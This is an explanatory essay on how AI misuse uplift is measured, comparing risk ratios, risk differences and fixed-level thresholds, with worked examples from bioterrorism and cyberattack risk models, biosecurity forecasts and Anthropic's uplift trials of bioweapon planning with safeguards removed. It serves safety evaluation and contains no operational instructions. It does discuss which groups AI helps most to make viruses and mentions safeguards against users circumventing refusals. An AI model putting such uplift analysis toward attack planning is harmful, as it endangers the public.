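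But the advantage depends on how AI helps. When AI improves a necessary step, the difference is (a′ − a) × r, so anything that changes a person's chance of passing the other steps also changes the difference, and the list of relevant characteristics is no longer short. Colnet and colleagues acknowledge that the difference also depends on the baseline in Russian roulette, but that dependence almost disappears when the baseline is low, because q(1 − p0) is nearly q. The risk difference is therefore a good choice when AI provides a second route and the baseline is low, but a poor one when AI improves a necessary step.

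Reweighting also requires what statisticians call overlap, meaning that the trial must include every kind of person found in the population of interest. If the trial's novices have a baseline of 1% and the novices of interest have a baseline of 0.1%, reweighting won't help because no group in the trial represents them. The researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that the people of greatest interest in security studies often can't be recruited. Trials instead use students, professionals or subject experts, whose motives and constraints differ from those of real attackers. The evaluator then has to extrapolate, and the choice of measure again depends on an assumption about how AI helps.

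When the trial can't settle that assumption, reporting a range makes more sense than choosing one measure. In the opening example, the range is 0.2% to about 25%, or up to 40% if AI fully makes up for the skill these people lack. Evidence about the mechanism, such as a small test on people with the lowest baseline, can narrow the range far more than a larger version of the original trial.

### Baselines that move

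So far the baseline has meant success without AI, but that is becoming harder to observe because many everyday tools now include AI. Search engines, for example, show AI-written summaries. The practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said this spread makes it hard to define a realistic control condition.

Suppose that 0.1% of people succeed without any AI, 0.4% with ordinary search that includes AI summaries, and 1% with the model under test. For the same model and users, the risk ratio is 10 and the difference is 0.9 percentage points when the baseline is no AI, but 2.5 and 0.6 points when the baseline is ordinary search.

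The right control arm depends on the question. A company deciding whether to release a model may want to know what the model adds to the tools people already have, in which case the control arm should include AI summaries. A government that wants to know how much AI as a whole has increased the danger needs a control arm without them. Applying a result from one comparison to the baseline from the other is a mistake. Multiplying the 0.4% baseline by the ratio of 10 would predict a success rate of 4%, four times the true figure, because it counts the help from AI summaries twice.

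Comparing each new model only with current tools creates a different problem. One interviewee called it a "boiling frog" problem, after the frog that supposedly doesn't notice water heating up slowly. Suppose that success without AI is 0.1% and that each generation of models triples the rate of the one before, which by then everyone is using:

| Model generation | Success rate | Compared with the previous tools | Compared with no AI |
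| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.3% | 3×, 0.2 points | 3×, 0.2 points |
| Second | 0.9% | 3×, 0.6 points | 9×, 0.8 points |
| Third | 2.7% | 3×, 1.8 points | 27×, 2.6 points |
| Fourth | 8.1% | 3×, 5.4 points | 81×, 8.0 points |

The uplift is threefold in every trial that uses current tools as its control, even though the success rate rises to 81 times its original level. The risk difference grows from one trial to the next, but it leaves out the increases from earlier generations. Only the success rate itself, or a comparison with a fixed starting point, shows the total increase.

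A new control arm without AI will become less realistic as people forget how to work that way. To keep a fixed baseline, researchers could reuse the control results from an older trial with the same tasks, but the comparison would no longer be randomized, and the two groups might differ in education, equipment or experience. Interviewees suggested agreeing on standard control conditions for common settings and stating exactly which tools a new system replaces. Later readers could then at least tell whether two trials used comparable baselines.

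The success rate with AI also changes over time, even if the model doesn't. One interviewee expected little uplift among people who had never used generative AI, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning about it. Another said that safety researchers often confuse how well people can use a model now with how well they will use it a few years after its release. A trial measures how well people use the model at the time of the trial. To predict how well they will use it later, an evaluator has to allow for more skilled users as well as a different baseline, and none of the four measures accounts for both.

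## Turning uplift into expected harm

To calculate expected harm, an evaluator who has estimated p0 and p1 for real attackers also needs to know how many people attempt the task and how much damage each success does. AI uplift on a task does no harm if nobody attempts it, but a rise of a hundredth of a percentage point in the success rate may be serious if one success could kill thousands of people.

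Expected harm is the number of attempts, times the probability that each succeeds, times the damage done by a success. Let N be the number of attempts in a year and D the average damage per success. If AI changes only the probability of success, then

added expected harm = N × D × (p1 − p0)

Since p1 is p0 times the risk ratio, this is the same as

added expected harm = N × D × p0 × (risk ratio − 1)

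Multiplying the risk difference by the number of attempts (N) and the harm per success (D) gives the added harm. Calculating it from the risk ratio also requires the baseline success rate. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a fraud that costs the victim $50,000 each time it succeeds. A risk difference of two percentage points means 20 more successes and $1 million more in losses a year, whatever the baseline. With a risk ratio of 3, the added losses are $100,000 if the baseline is 0.1% and $10 million if it is 10%.

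The odds ratio has the same limitation as the risk ratio. The number needed to treat works as well as the difference, because dividing N by it gives the number of extra successes. The failure ratio works nearly as well when success is rare.

### Two groups of attackers

Suppose that 200 novices and five trained people attempt the same attack each year, and AI helps both groups:

| | Novices | Trained people |
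| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts | 200 | 5 |
| Success without AI | 0.01% | 5% |
| Success with AI | 0.1% | 10% |
| Risk ratio | 10 | 2 |
| Risk difference | 0.09 points | 5 points |
| Expected successes without AI | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Expected successes with AI | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Added expected successes | 0.18 | 0.25 |

The trained people add more expected harm, even though AI multiplies the novices' chances of success by a factor five times as large. But the risk difference exaggerates the gap in harm. It is 56 times as large for the trained people, while they add only 1.4 times as many expected successes. If there were 400 novices instead of 200, they would add 0.36 expected successes, more than the trained people.

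The switch happens at 278 novices, or at 556 if a trained person's success does twice as much damage as a novice's. Few evaluators could estimate the number of would-be attackers that precisely, so a ranking like this one can easily be wrong even if the trial measured both success rates perfectly.

For the two groups together, expected successes rise from 0.27 to 0.70, a ratio of 2.6. The probability of at least one success in a year rises from about 24% to 52%. That probability may matter more than the expected number if the first success would be a catastrophe. The probability and the expected number are almost equal when both are small.

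### When AI changes the number of attempts

AI may also lead more people to try, because the attack looks easier or costs less time. If N0 people try without AI and N1 try with it, then

added expected harm = D × (N1p1 − N0p0)

The part in brackets can be split up:

N1p1 − N0p0 = N0(p1 − p0) + (N1 − N0)p1

Among people who would have tried anyway, AI adds to expected harm only by raising their success rate. People who try because of AI would otherwise have done no harm, so their whole success rate counts. If AI raises the number of novices who try from 200 to 400, it adds 0.18 expected successes among the original 200 and 0.20 among the newcomers, assuming the newcomers are equally able.

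An uplift trial can't measure how AI changes the number of people who attempt a task, because the researchers recruit the participants and ask them all to try. AI can even lower the success rate in a trial while increasing the expected harm from the task. If 50 people a year attempt the task without AI and 10% succeed, but 100 attempt it with AI and 8% succeed, the number of successes rises from five to eight a year. A trial would find a risk difference of −2 percentage points and a risk ratio of 0.8.

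Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, models both effects for epidemics started by individuals or very small groups. The main scenario is a future AI system that can coach people through laboratory work and help them plan an attack. These are Righetti's central estimates, with the ratios, differences and added numbers calculated from them:

| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
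| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make a virus with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Risk ratio | 2 | 11 | 10 |
| Risk difference | 20 points | 10 points | 0.9 points |
| Added capable people | 30,000 | 2 million | 1.8 million |
| Would try in a year, without AI | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
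| Would try in a year, with AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

The PhDs have by far the largest risk difference, but there are so few of them that they add the fewest capable people. The 0.9-point rise among other people adds 60 times as many as the PhDs add. Righetti also assumes that AI doubles the rate of trying in the two groups with less training.

After allowing for people the authorities would stop, the report estimates that 89,000 people could engineer a virus without AI and 981,000 could with it. The annual probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Risk rises only about sevenfold while the number of capable people rises elevenfold, partly because most of the added people are less likely to try than the PhDs.

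These estimates are very uncertain. The 90% interval for the probability with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%. Multiplying the central estimates also doesn't reproduce the published totals exactly. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower medians. In their estimates, the annual probability rises from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 8,000.

### When one success is catastrophic

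AI might double the success rate of both a common fraud and a rare, catastrophic attack:

| | Fraud | Catastrophic attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts per year | 10,000 | 10 |
| Success without AI | 20% | 0.01% |
| Success with AI | 40% | 0.02% |
| Risk difference | 20 points | 0.01 points |
| Added successes per year | 2,000 | 0.001 |
| Damage per success | $5,000 | $100 billion |
| Added expected harm per year | $10 million | $100 million |

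The attack's risk difference is 2,000 times smaller, but its added expected harm is ten times larger. A difference in percentage points can therefore be as misleading as a ratio if the reader assumes that a small difference means little harm.

An average also doesn't show how the harm is spread over time. AI causes about 2,000 extra frauds every year, but only one extra attack in about a thousand years. The expected-harm formula treats a guaranteed loss of $100 million as equal to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $100 billion. A government could reasonably consider the second worse, since a country can absorb a $100 million loss every year but might not recover from a $100 billion loss.

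Uplift trials provide no information about D, but errors in D matter just as much as errors in uplift. If the attack would do $10 billion of damage instead of $100 billion, the added harm in the two rows would be equal.

### The case for absolute measures

In 1959, during the dispute over whether smoking causes lung cancer, the biostatistician Jerome Cornfield recommended using relative measures to judge whether an apparent effect might not be causal, and absolute measures to judge "the public health significance of an effect known to be causal" (quoted in Brown, 2022, *Relative risk reduction*).

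A large ratio can help show causation because hidden differences between groups are less likely to explain it. If smokers get lung cancer nine times as often as non-smokers, and a hidden gene is the real cause, that gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers. This argument is more useful for reports of real attacks than for uplift trials, where random assignment already balances hidden differences on average. If attackers who use AI succeed more often than others, the ratio indicates how large a difference in skill or resources would be needed to explain the gap without AI.

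On Cornfield's advice, researchers should therefore prefer the absolute measure once a trial has established that AI has an effect. Sprenger and Stegenga (2017) go further in *Three Arguments for Absolute Outcome Measures*, arguing that medical research should always use and report absolute measures.

Sprenger and Stegenga first argue that ratios lead people to overestimate effects. In the Helsinki Heart Study, a drug reduced the rate of cardiac disease from 4.1% to 2.7%. Researchers presented this result to doctors as if it came from two drugs, one with a "34%" reduction and one with a "1.4%" reduction. The doctors were much more likely to prescribe the first. Knowing the baseline doesn't always help. In another experiment, researchers told patients that their risk of dying was 50% and that a medication would halve it. Only 28% concluded that treating 100 people would prevent 25 deaths,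 and 48% thought it would prevent 50. Sprenger and Stegenga's explanation is that people apply the percentage to everyone who takes the drug, when it applies only to those who would have become ill.

Someone who reads that AI makes novices ten times as likely to succeed could make a similar mistake and imagine that many now succeed. A reader may also make the opposite mistake and dismiss an uplift of 0.09 percentage points without asking how many people will try or what a success would do. The first mistake can lead to needless restrictions and the second to a disaster. The finding that ratios impress people more doesn't show which mistake is more likely or more harmful in the case of misuse.

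Their argument from decision theory is more decisive. A patient is choosing between treatments A and B, which cost a and b, including side effects. Recovery has value u and failure to recover has value u′. The patient should choose A if its expected value is higher, which is true when

P(recovery with A) − P(recovery with B) > (a − b)/(u − u′)

The left-hand side is the risk difference. Rewriting it as a ratio introduces the probability of recovery with B, so the same ratio can favour either treatment, depending on that probability.

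A company deciding on a safeguard faces a similar calculation. Suppose the safeguard would remove all of the uplift and cost $10 million a year, and that 1,000 people a year attempt an attack that does $1 million of damage if it succeeds. The safeguard is worth its cost if the risk difference is more than one percentage point. Whether a risk ratio of 10 meets that threshold depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 0.01%, AI adds $0.9 million of expected harm a year and the safeguard costs too much, but with a baseline of 1%, AI adds $90 million and the safeguard is worth its cost.

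Jäntgen (2023), in *How to Measure Effect Sizes for Rational Decision Making*, shows the limits of this proof. If the options cost the same, the ratio is enough, because the patient only needs to know which works better. If the treatments come from different trials, neither measure is enough without information about the baselines. Suppose one AI model adds five percentage points in its trial and a second model adds three in another. If the control arms succeeded at the same rate, the success rate with the first model is two points higher, even if the control rate is unknown. But if the baselines were 1% and 10%, success with AI was 6% for the first model and 13% for the second. Once the baselines are known, ratios and differences provide the same information.

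Another limit of the proof matters more for misuse: it assumes that the risk difference in the trial is also the difference for the person making the decision, which Sprenger and Stegenga acknowledge is an idealization. This assumption often fails for real attackers, whose baseline may be far below that of the trial's participants. The formula for expected harm requires the attackers' risk difference, and the best estimate of that may come from multiplying their baseline by the trial's ratio and then subtracting the baseline.

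Sprenger and Stegenga's remaining argument concerns causal strength. If a cause works only through an intermediate step, the risk differences along the chain multiply. Suppose AI raises the share of people who produce a sound plan from 20% to 50%, and people succeed 10% of the time with a sound plan and 2% without one. The risk difference for the whole chain is 0.30 × 0.08, or 2.4 percentage points. The risk ratios for the two links are 2.5 and 5, but the ratio for the whole chain is about 1.7, which can't be calculated from those two ratios alone.

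They also criticize ratios for staying constant when researchers add an unrelated event to the outcome. A drug that halves the risk of heart attacks but does nothing for migraines also halves the risk of having both. They consider this misleading because it suggests that the drug affects migraines.

For misuse, the same property is often an advantage. If a full attack includes steps that the trial left out and that AI doesn't affect, the ratio from the trial can still apply to the full attack. But Sprenger and Stegenga are right that we can't tell from the ratio how much those steps limit the harm.

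### The case for keeping both

Hoefer and Krauss (2021), in *Measures of effectiveness in medical research*, reject the idea that absolute measures should come first and relative measures should appear only sometimes. They imagine a vaccine that lowers a traveller's risk of catching a tropical disease from 1.5% to 0.3%. The disease kills people or disables them for life, but a traveller whose doctor mentions only the reduction of 1.2 percentage points might not bother with the vaccine. Hoefer and Krauss think the traveller would be much more likely to see the point of it after also hearing that it cuts the risk by 80%.

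In *Red herrings about relative measures*, Stegenga replies that the example proves little. If the vaccine has no downside, any sensible measure shows that it is worth taking. If it has one, the traveller must weigh it against the benefit, which only the absolute measure makes possible. Stegenga also objects to choosing a figure in order to push people toward the decision someone else prefers.

I find Stegenga more persuasive about the traveller's decision. A 1.2-point reduction in the risk of death is large, and the traveller's mistake is to ignore how bad the disease is. The equivalent mistake with AI is to ignore D. A ratio doesn't correct this mistake, because an uplift of 10× sounds equally alarming for a prank and for an epidemic.

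Hoefer and Krauss have a better case when the decision concerns people who weren't in the trial, because applying the result to them requires the baseline, which a risk difference alone doesn't include. Jäntgen points out that the two probabilities are always enough to choose between treatments. An evaluator can also calculate either measure from those probabilities.

Stegenga cited a trial of a bone drug in which hip fractures fell from 2% to 1% to illustrate how a 50% reduction can be tiny in absolute terms. Hoefer and Krauss object that the trial was mainly about spinal fractures, which fell from 15% to 8%. The relative reduction was nearly the same, but the absolute reduction was seven times as large for the spine. Similarly, a small risk difference for one kind of attack doesn't show that a model is safe. Evaluators have to add up the expected harm from every kind of attack that the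 model makes easier.

### Where ratios are more useful

Records of past attacks give ratios an advantage that the usual formula hides. The number of successful attacks in a normal year is N × p0. If evaluators know that product, they don't need to know N or p0 separately:

added successes = past successes per year × (risk ratio − 1)

Suppose criminals succeed with one kind of attack 40 times a year, and AI makes each attempt 1.5 times as likely to succeed. If the number of attempts doesn't change, AI adds 20 successes a year, whether the original 40 came from 400 attempts or 40,000. To get the same answer from a risk difference, evaluators would have to know the number of attempts, and failed attempts seldom become public. If evaluators know the total damage from past attacks, they can multiply it by 0.5 to estimate the added damage, without estimating the damage per success.

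This works for common crimes if the ratio from the trial applies to real criminals and the records come from before they began using AI. It is much less useful for catastrophes that have never happened. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) notes that the lack of recent biological attacks sets an upper limit on the baseline. But that limit may be too high to help. If no attack of some kind has succeeded in 50 years, the rule of three allows a rate of up to 0.06 a year. A risk ratio of 10 would then add anywhere from almost nothing to 0.54 attacks a year.

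Ratios may also give an earlier warning. Suppose each generation of models multiplies novices' success by ten, from 0.001% without AI to 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The first generation looks harmless because it adds only 0.009 percentage points. But the ratio is already ten, and repeated tenfold increases would become dangerous within a few generations.

The ratio is hard to measure. A trial with the usual 80% power would need about 107,000 people per arm to detect a rise from 0.001% to 0.01%. A trial of realistic size could measure the ratio of complete successes only once the absolute difference was no longer tiny, so an early warning would have to come from partial progress. The trend might also stop, and a ratio of 10 doesn't show whether success is one in a hundred or one in a billion, so evaluators also need the success rate to judge how much time is left.

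### Models of cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, report their main results as ratios. They modeled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, they estimated the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. Multiplying these four estimates gives the expected annual loss in dollars.

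Efficacy uplift is the probability of success with AI divided by the probability without it, which is the risk ratio. Volume uplift is the number of attacks with AI divided by the number without it. If AI doubles the number of attackers, increases attempts per attacker by half, triples the success rate and leaves the damage per successful attack unchanged, expected loss rises by a factor of 2 × 1.5 × 3, or 9, so a baseline expected loss of $10 million becomes $90 million.

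Ratios make it easy to divide such an increase among the factors behind it. Murray and colleagues take the logarithm of each factor, which turns the product into a sum. In this example, the higher success rate accounts for half of the increase, the extra attackers for 32% and the extra attempts for 18%. If the increase is divided in dollars instead, each factor's share depends on the order in which the factors are applied. Doubling the number of attackers adds $10 million if it comes first and $45 million if it comes last.

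The estimates came more from judgment than from trials. Nine cybersecurity experts considered one ransomware scenario and estimated how attackers would perform with AI that could solve particular benchmark tasks. For the other scenarios, the researchers used a language model to simulate five different experts. For the ransomware scenario, the human experts predicted much larger increases than the language model did, sometimes more than ten times as large.

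With the best AI of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and the ratio of losses with AI to losses without it was highest for phishing by amateurs. Another scenario could still have added more harm, because the added loss also depends on the baseline. Multiplying a $10 million loss by five adds $40 million, while raising a $1 billion loss by 20% adds $200 million. The model calculates losses in dollars before dividing them, so it also gives the differences, which better show where defenders could prevent the most damage.

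In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected losses fell. The language model predicted that AI tools would cause these attackers some difficulties, but part of the fall occurred because its estimates with AI covered a narrower and more symmetric range than its baseline estimates. This removed some extreme losses that had raised the baseline average, so the ratio could fall even without much change in a typical attack. Murray and colleagues describe all their results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

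### Uplift as a difference in risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines uplift as the expected annual harm done by novices with an AI assistant minus the expected annual harm they would do without it. The paper's model of these harms is part of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low.

The model allows for the fact that some people will work on an attack for longer than others. Experts estimate the number of attempts a year, a, and the damage per success, D. They also estimate how likely an attempt is to last for any given time t, written f(t), and the probability of success after that much work, p(t). Expected harm is then

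a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average success rate across attackers who differ in how long they are willing to work. Suppose half of 20 attackers would spend a month and half would spend six months. Without AI, their chances of success are 0% and 1%, so the average is 0.5%. If the assistant raises these chances to 0.5% and 4%, the average becomes 2.25%, and the assistant adds 20 × 1.75%, or 0.35 expected successes. A trial that gave everyone a month would have found an infinite ratio and a difference of only half a percentage point, and would have missed the three-point gain among attackers who work for six months.

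Unlike Murray and colleagues, Clymer and colleagues hold the number of attempts fixed. They say that some of their model's assumptions are false but that evaluators can make all of them conservative, for example by using the larger number of attempts expected once AI is available. When success without AI is rare, this gives nearly the correct result. In the earlier example, AI raises the number of novices from 200 to 400, and using 400 throughout gives 0.36 added successes instead of the correct 0.38. With a high baseline, the error would be much larger because the calculation would subtract many baseline successes for attempts that nobody would have made without AI.

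A difference in annual deaths or dollars is also easier to compare with a limit on acceptable harm, and a safety case needs that comparison. But both models start by multiplying attempts, success and damage. Anyone who has the expected harm with and without AI can calculate either the ratio or the difference.

### Forecasts of human-caused epidemics

Forecasters can also estimate the final risk directly. In a 2025 survey, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then said how various AI capabilities would change their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these medians for the experts:

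| Scenario | Annual risk | Ratio to baseline | Difference from baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0.3% | 1 | 0 |
| AI matches a top team on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% | 5 | 1.2 points |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 4.2 | 0.95 points |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 1.3 | 0.1 points |

The experts judged that two safeguards together would remove almost 90% of the added risk. The first is a set of measures to stop users from getting around a model's refusals. The second is a legal requirement that companies selling synthetic genetic material screen their customers and orders.

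The fivefold increase, though only 1.2 percentage points, adds substantial expected harm because D is very large. With at least 100,000 deaths per epidemic, it means at least 1,200 added deaths a year on average. Even the 0.1 points that remain with safeguards would mean at least 100 a year.

These conditional forecasts may not measure the effect of AI alone. Most participants expected AI to match the top virology team only after 2030, yet OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. When Parry and colleagues later surveyed a different group of experts and superforecasters about a similar outcome, the median risk for 2028 was still 0.3%, not 1.5%. The groups and questions differed, but the result suggests people may react less to a capability once it exists than they say they will when it is hypothetical.

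Parry and colleagues also asked how the results of a future laboratory trial would change the forecasts. If 5% of novices succeeded without AI and 25% with it, the median forecast of annual outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If 50% succeeded with AI, it would rise to 1.3%. A fivefold increase in novices' success rate therefore corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase in forecast outbreak risk, and a tenfold increase corresponded to a 4.3-fold increase.

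Both answers are roughly what one would expect if about a third of the baseline risk grew in proportion to novices' success and the rest didn't change. That split is plausible because the definition of a human-caused outbreak included laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks, and states and trained scientists don't need the help that a novice does. Multiplying the whole 0.3% by the trial's ratio of 5 would give a risk of 1.5%, about twice what these forecasters expected.

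## Setting a threshold as a ratio, a difference or a fixed level

AI companies try to decide before testing a model which results would make them add safeguards or withhold it. For an uplift trial, a company can write this threshold as a ratio, such as people with AI succeeding at least five times as often as people without it. It can also write it as a difference, such as AI adding at least 20 percentage points, or as a fixed level, such as half of the people with AI succeeding, whatever happens in the control arm. The success rate with AI that would cross each threshold depends on the baseline:

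| Baseline | At least 5× | At least 20 points more | At least 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 20.1% | 50% |
| 5% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 10% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| 25% | impossible | 45% | 50% |
| 60% | impossible | 80% | already crossed |
| 85% | impossible | impossible | already crossed |

A ratio threshold protects against a model that multiplies a danger, even one that is still rare. But at a very low baseline, a model can cross a 5× threshold by raising the success rate from one in a million to five in a million. At a high baseline, a ratio threshold misses gains among the most capable people. If the baseline success rate p0 is above 20%, no model can reach 5×, because the ratio cannot exceed 1/p0. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that states may get less relative uplift because they are already capable, but that modest gains could matter more for them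 because they have specialists, private data and advanced laboratories. A state program whose chance of success rose from 40% to 80% would have an uplift of only 2×.

A difference threshold limits extra successes. A company can derive it from a limit on added harm by dividing that limit by the product of the number of attempts and the damage per success. When the baseline is very low, a difference threshold is almost the same as a fixed level, and a large relative increase can fall below it. For example, a rise from 0.1% to 10% is a hundredfold increase but doesn't reach a threshold of 20 percentage points. No increase can reach that threshold when the baseline is above 80%.

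A fixed level detects a dangerous success rate regardless of which tools produced it. It doesn't require a control arm, and it still detects the danger when the baseline rises. But it gives no warning at a very low baseline until success has become common, and it raises false alarms at a high one. On the Long-Form Virology benchmark described earlier, novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it, so the models would have crossed a 50% threshold without improving the average score.

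### Anthropic's trial in May 2025

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes the trial that contributed to Opus 4's stricter safety designation. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had one of the models with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a rubric covering the key steps.

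| Group | Average score | Ratio | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 25% ± 13% | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 | 17 points |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 | 38 points |

Anthropic had concluded from its threat analysis that an uplift of 5× or more would create significant additional risk, while 2.8× or less would keep risk acceptable. But the control group scored 25%, so even if everyone using Opus 4 had written a perfect plan, the ratio would have been only 4×. A score of 70% would have given 2.8×, and any score above that would have fallen in the undecided range between the two limits.

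Opus 4's score was seven points below that lower limit. Anthropic judged this close enough that it could not rule out the need for stronger protection, so it released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards as a precaution. It released Sonnet 4 under its previous standard. The caution was sensible because the ratio depended heavily on a small control group. If that group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same score of 63% would have given a ratio of 2.86, which is above the limit.

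Every participant also made at least one critical error. If Anthropic had counted only plans without such errors, neither arm would have had any successes, so the difference would have been zero and the ratio undefined.

### The 80% score and "raw uplift"

The 5× limit originally referred to a "real-world" trial, which would also test hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, which covers an earlier model, gives the same limits of 5× and 2.8× for this trial. The baseline in such a trial would presumably be far below 25%. If it were 1%, a model would reach 5× by raising success to 5%.

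Anthropic applied similar limits to written plans and considered them conservative, since written plans are a much weaker proxy for a real attack. That view is reasonable if AI helps more with writing a plan than with carrying it out. But gains at separate steps can compound, as in the earlier five-step task, so a ratio of scores may also understate the uplift in end-to-end success.

Anthropic also set fixed levels in advance for the Claude 3.7 Sonnet trials. An average score of 80% with AI would indicate capabilities that needed stricter safeguards, while a score below 50% would suggest that several key steps were wrong. Outside participants averaged 24% without AI and 50% with it, and Anthropic employees averaged 27% and 57%. The ratio was about 2.1 in both groups. Anthropic later reported a ratio of 1.53 for this model, after Deloitte updated its rubric.

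The May 2025 criteria accept a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8 as an alternative to 5×, but Anthropic doesn't define "raw uplift". The criteria no longer mention an 80% average score, but if raw uplift means the average score with AI, the two are the same. A model could then have met the criterion in the May trial by reaching 80%, which is 3.2 times the 25% baseline. If raw uplift means the difference between the two scores, a model would have needed 105%. That is impossible, and so is the 125% needed for 5×.

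Judging by the earlier card, the 0.8 criterion is more likely a score than a difference, although the word "uplift" suggests a difference. A score would make up for the ratio's ceiling, because an average of 80% is possible at any baseline and is easier to reach than 5× when the control score is above 16%.

### Counting critical failures

By April 2026, Anthropic was using a fixed level for a similar trial. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that biologists with PhDs, but no background in weapons or defense, had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology task. The rubric included 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic would consider the result notable if people with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 of these failures, which is 10% of the total.

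| Group | Size | Average critical failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 people | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working as an agent | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The internet-only control arm had six people, and the earlier trial had its own control arm of 11. Anthropic found that the Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better protocols than the control group. But Anthropic's criterion doesn't use the control arm's result, so a model can reach the threshold however well people do without AI. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, and nobody produced a complete one. The groups were not perfectly comparable, because people in the earlier trial had four days to use their 16 hours and the others had three.

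An average of 1.8 critical failures per protocol is a poor guide to how many people would succeed. If each of the 18 possible failures had an independent 10% chance of occurring, about 15% of protocols would have none. If every protocol had one or two, none would be flawless. The average would also be 1.8 if 90% of protocols were flawless and the rest failed on all 18 points. A threshold for the share of protocols with no critical failures would be a closer measure of success, although Anthropic stresses that even a perfect protocol would be difficult to carry out.

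Anthropic ran a second trial, without a control arm. Ten biologists with PhDs used Mythos Preview for up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic scenario. For the result to be notable, graders had to judge at least one plan both substantially improved by the model and credibly executable, and the results had to stand out from those of earlier models. No plan met this standard.

Without a control arm, graders had to judge what each person could have written alone. A criterion that needs only one good plan also becomes easier to meet as the trial grows. If 2% of plans were good enough, a trial of ten people would have an 18% chance of producing at least one, and a trial of 50 a 64% chance.

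### Replacing a scarce expert

Anthropic also changed its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons in 2026. In April, the threshold was whether a model could "significantly help" threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. Anthropic conceded that many models already met this threshold on a very literal reading, because they made such teams more productive in general.

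Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, instead bases its threshold on whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. A model crosses the threshold if it lets a well-resourced team do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists. This is a fixed level, set by a specialist's ability.

Anthropic's evaluations for Mythos 5 did not include the virology protocol trial, so they gave no new result against the limit of 1.8 failures. They did include several other human studies:

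- Five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models, planned catastrophic scenarios. All the plans had critical gaps.
- Seven chemists with the model and three with only the internet worked separately on a chemical task. Those with the model did significantly better.
- Six biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, worked on a defensive problem in plant biology. Two of the three teams with generalist biologists outperformed all three teams with specialists.

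The plant biology exercise gave the strongest sign that the model could replace specialists. But every team had the model, so the exercise shows that generalists could match specialists when both used AI. It doesn't measure how much AI improved either group.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold, though the judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially increase their chances of success. A threshold based on replacing experts can miss this kind of uplift. If a state program already employs a world-leading specialist, a model might raise the program's chance of success from 30% to 50% without replacing anyone. Despite concluding that the model did not cross the threshold, Anthropic restricted biological research in Claude Fable 5, the version for general use.

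In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reached the same conclusion, with some uncertainty. The company judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

### A reference point fixed in 2023

Any threshold for a ratio or a difference also needs a comparison point. Anthropic measures uplift against what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much less capable. OpenAI's safety framework measures it against the tools available in 2021.

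*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for major AI developers, gives the "boiling frog" problem described earlier as a reason for using a fixed year as the baseline. In the example where each generation of models tripled success, no generation would cross a 5× threshold against current tools. The second generation would cross it against the original baseline, with a ratio of 9.

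A baseline fixed to a past year is hard to reproduce in a trial. People recruited in 2026 use the 2026 internet, which may be more helpful than the internet of 2023. Suppose a control group scores 25% in 2026 but would have scored 20% with the 2023 tools. A score of 63% with AI is then about 2.5 times the 2026 control score but 3.15 times the 2023 score, so it exceeds a 2.8× limit only against the 2023 baseline.

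The Frontier Model Forum also warns that a fixed baseline year may become too inflexible as the wider risk changes. Once freely available models have raised the success rate far above its 2023 level, every new model of similar ability will cross the threshold, including those that add nothing to what attackers can already do. A company therefore also needs to compare new models with current tools.

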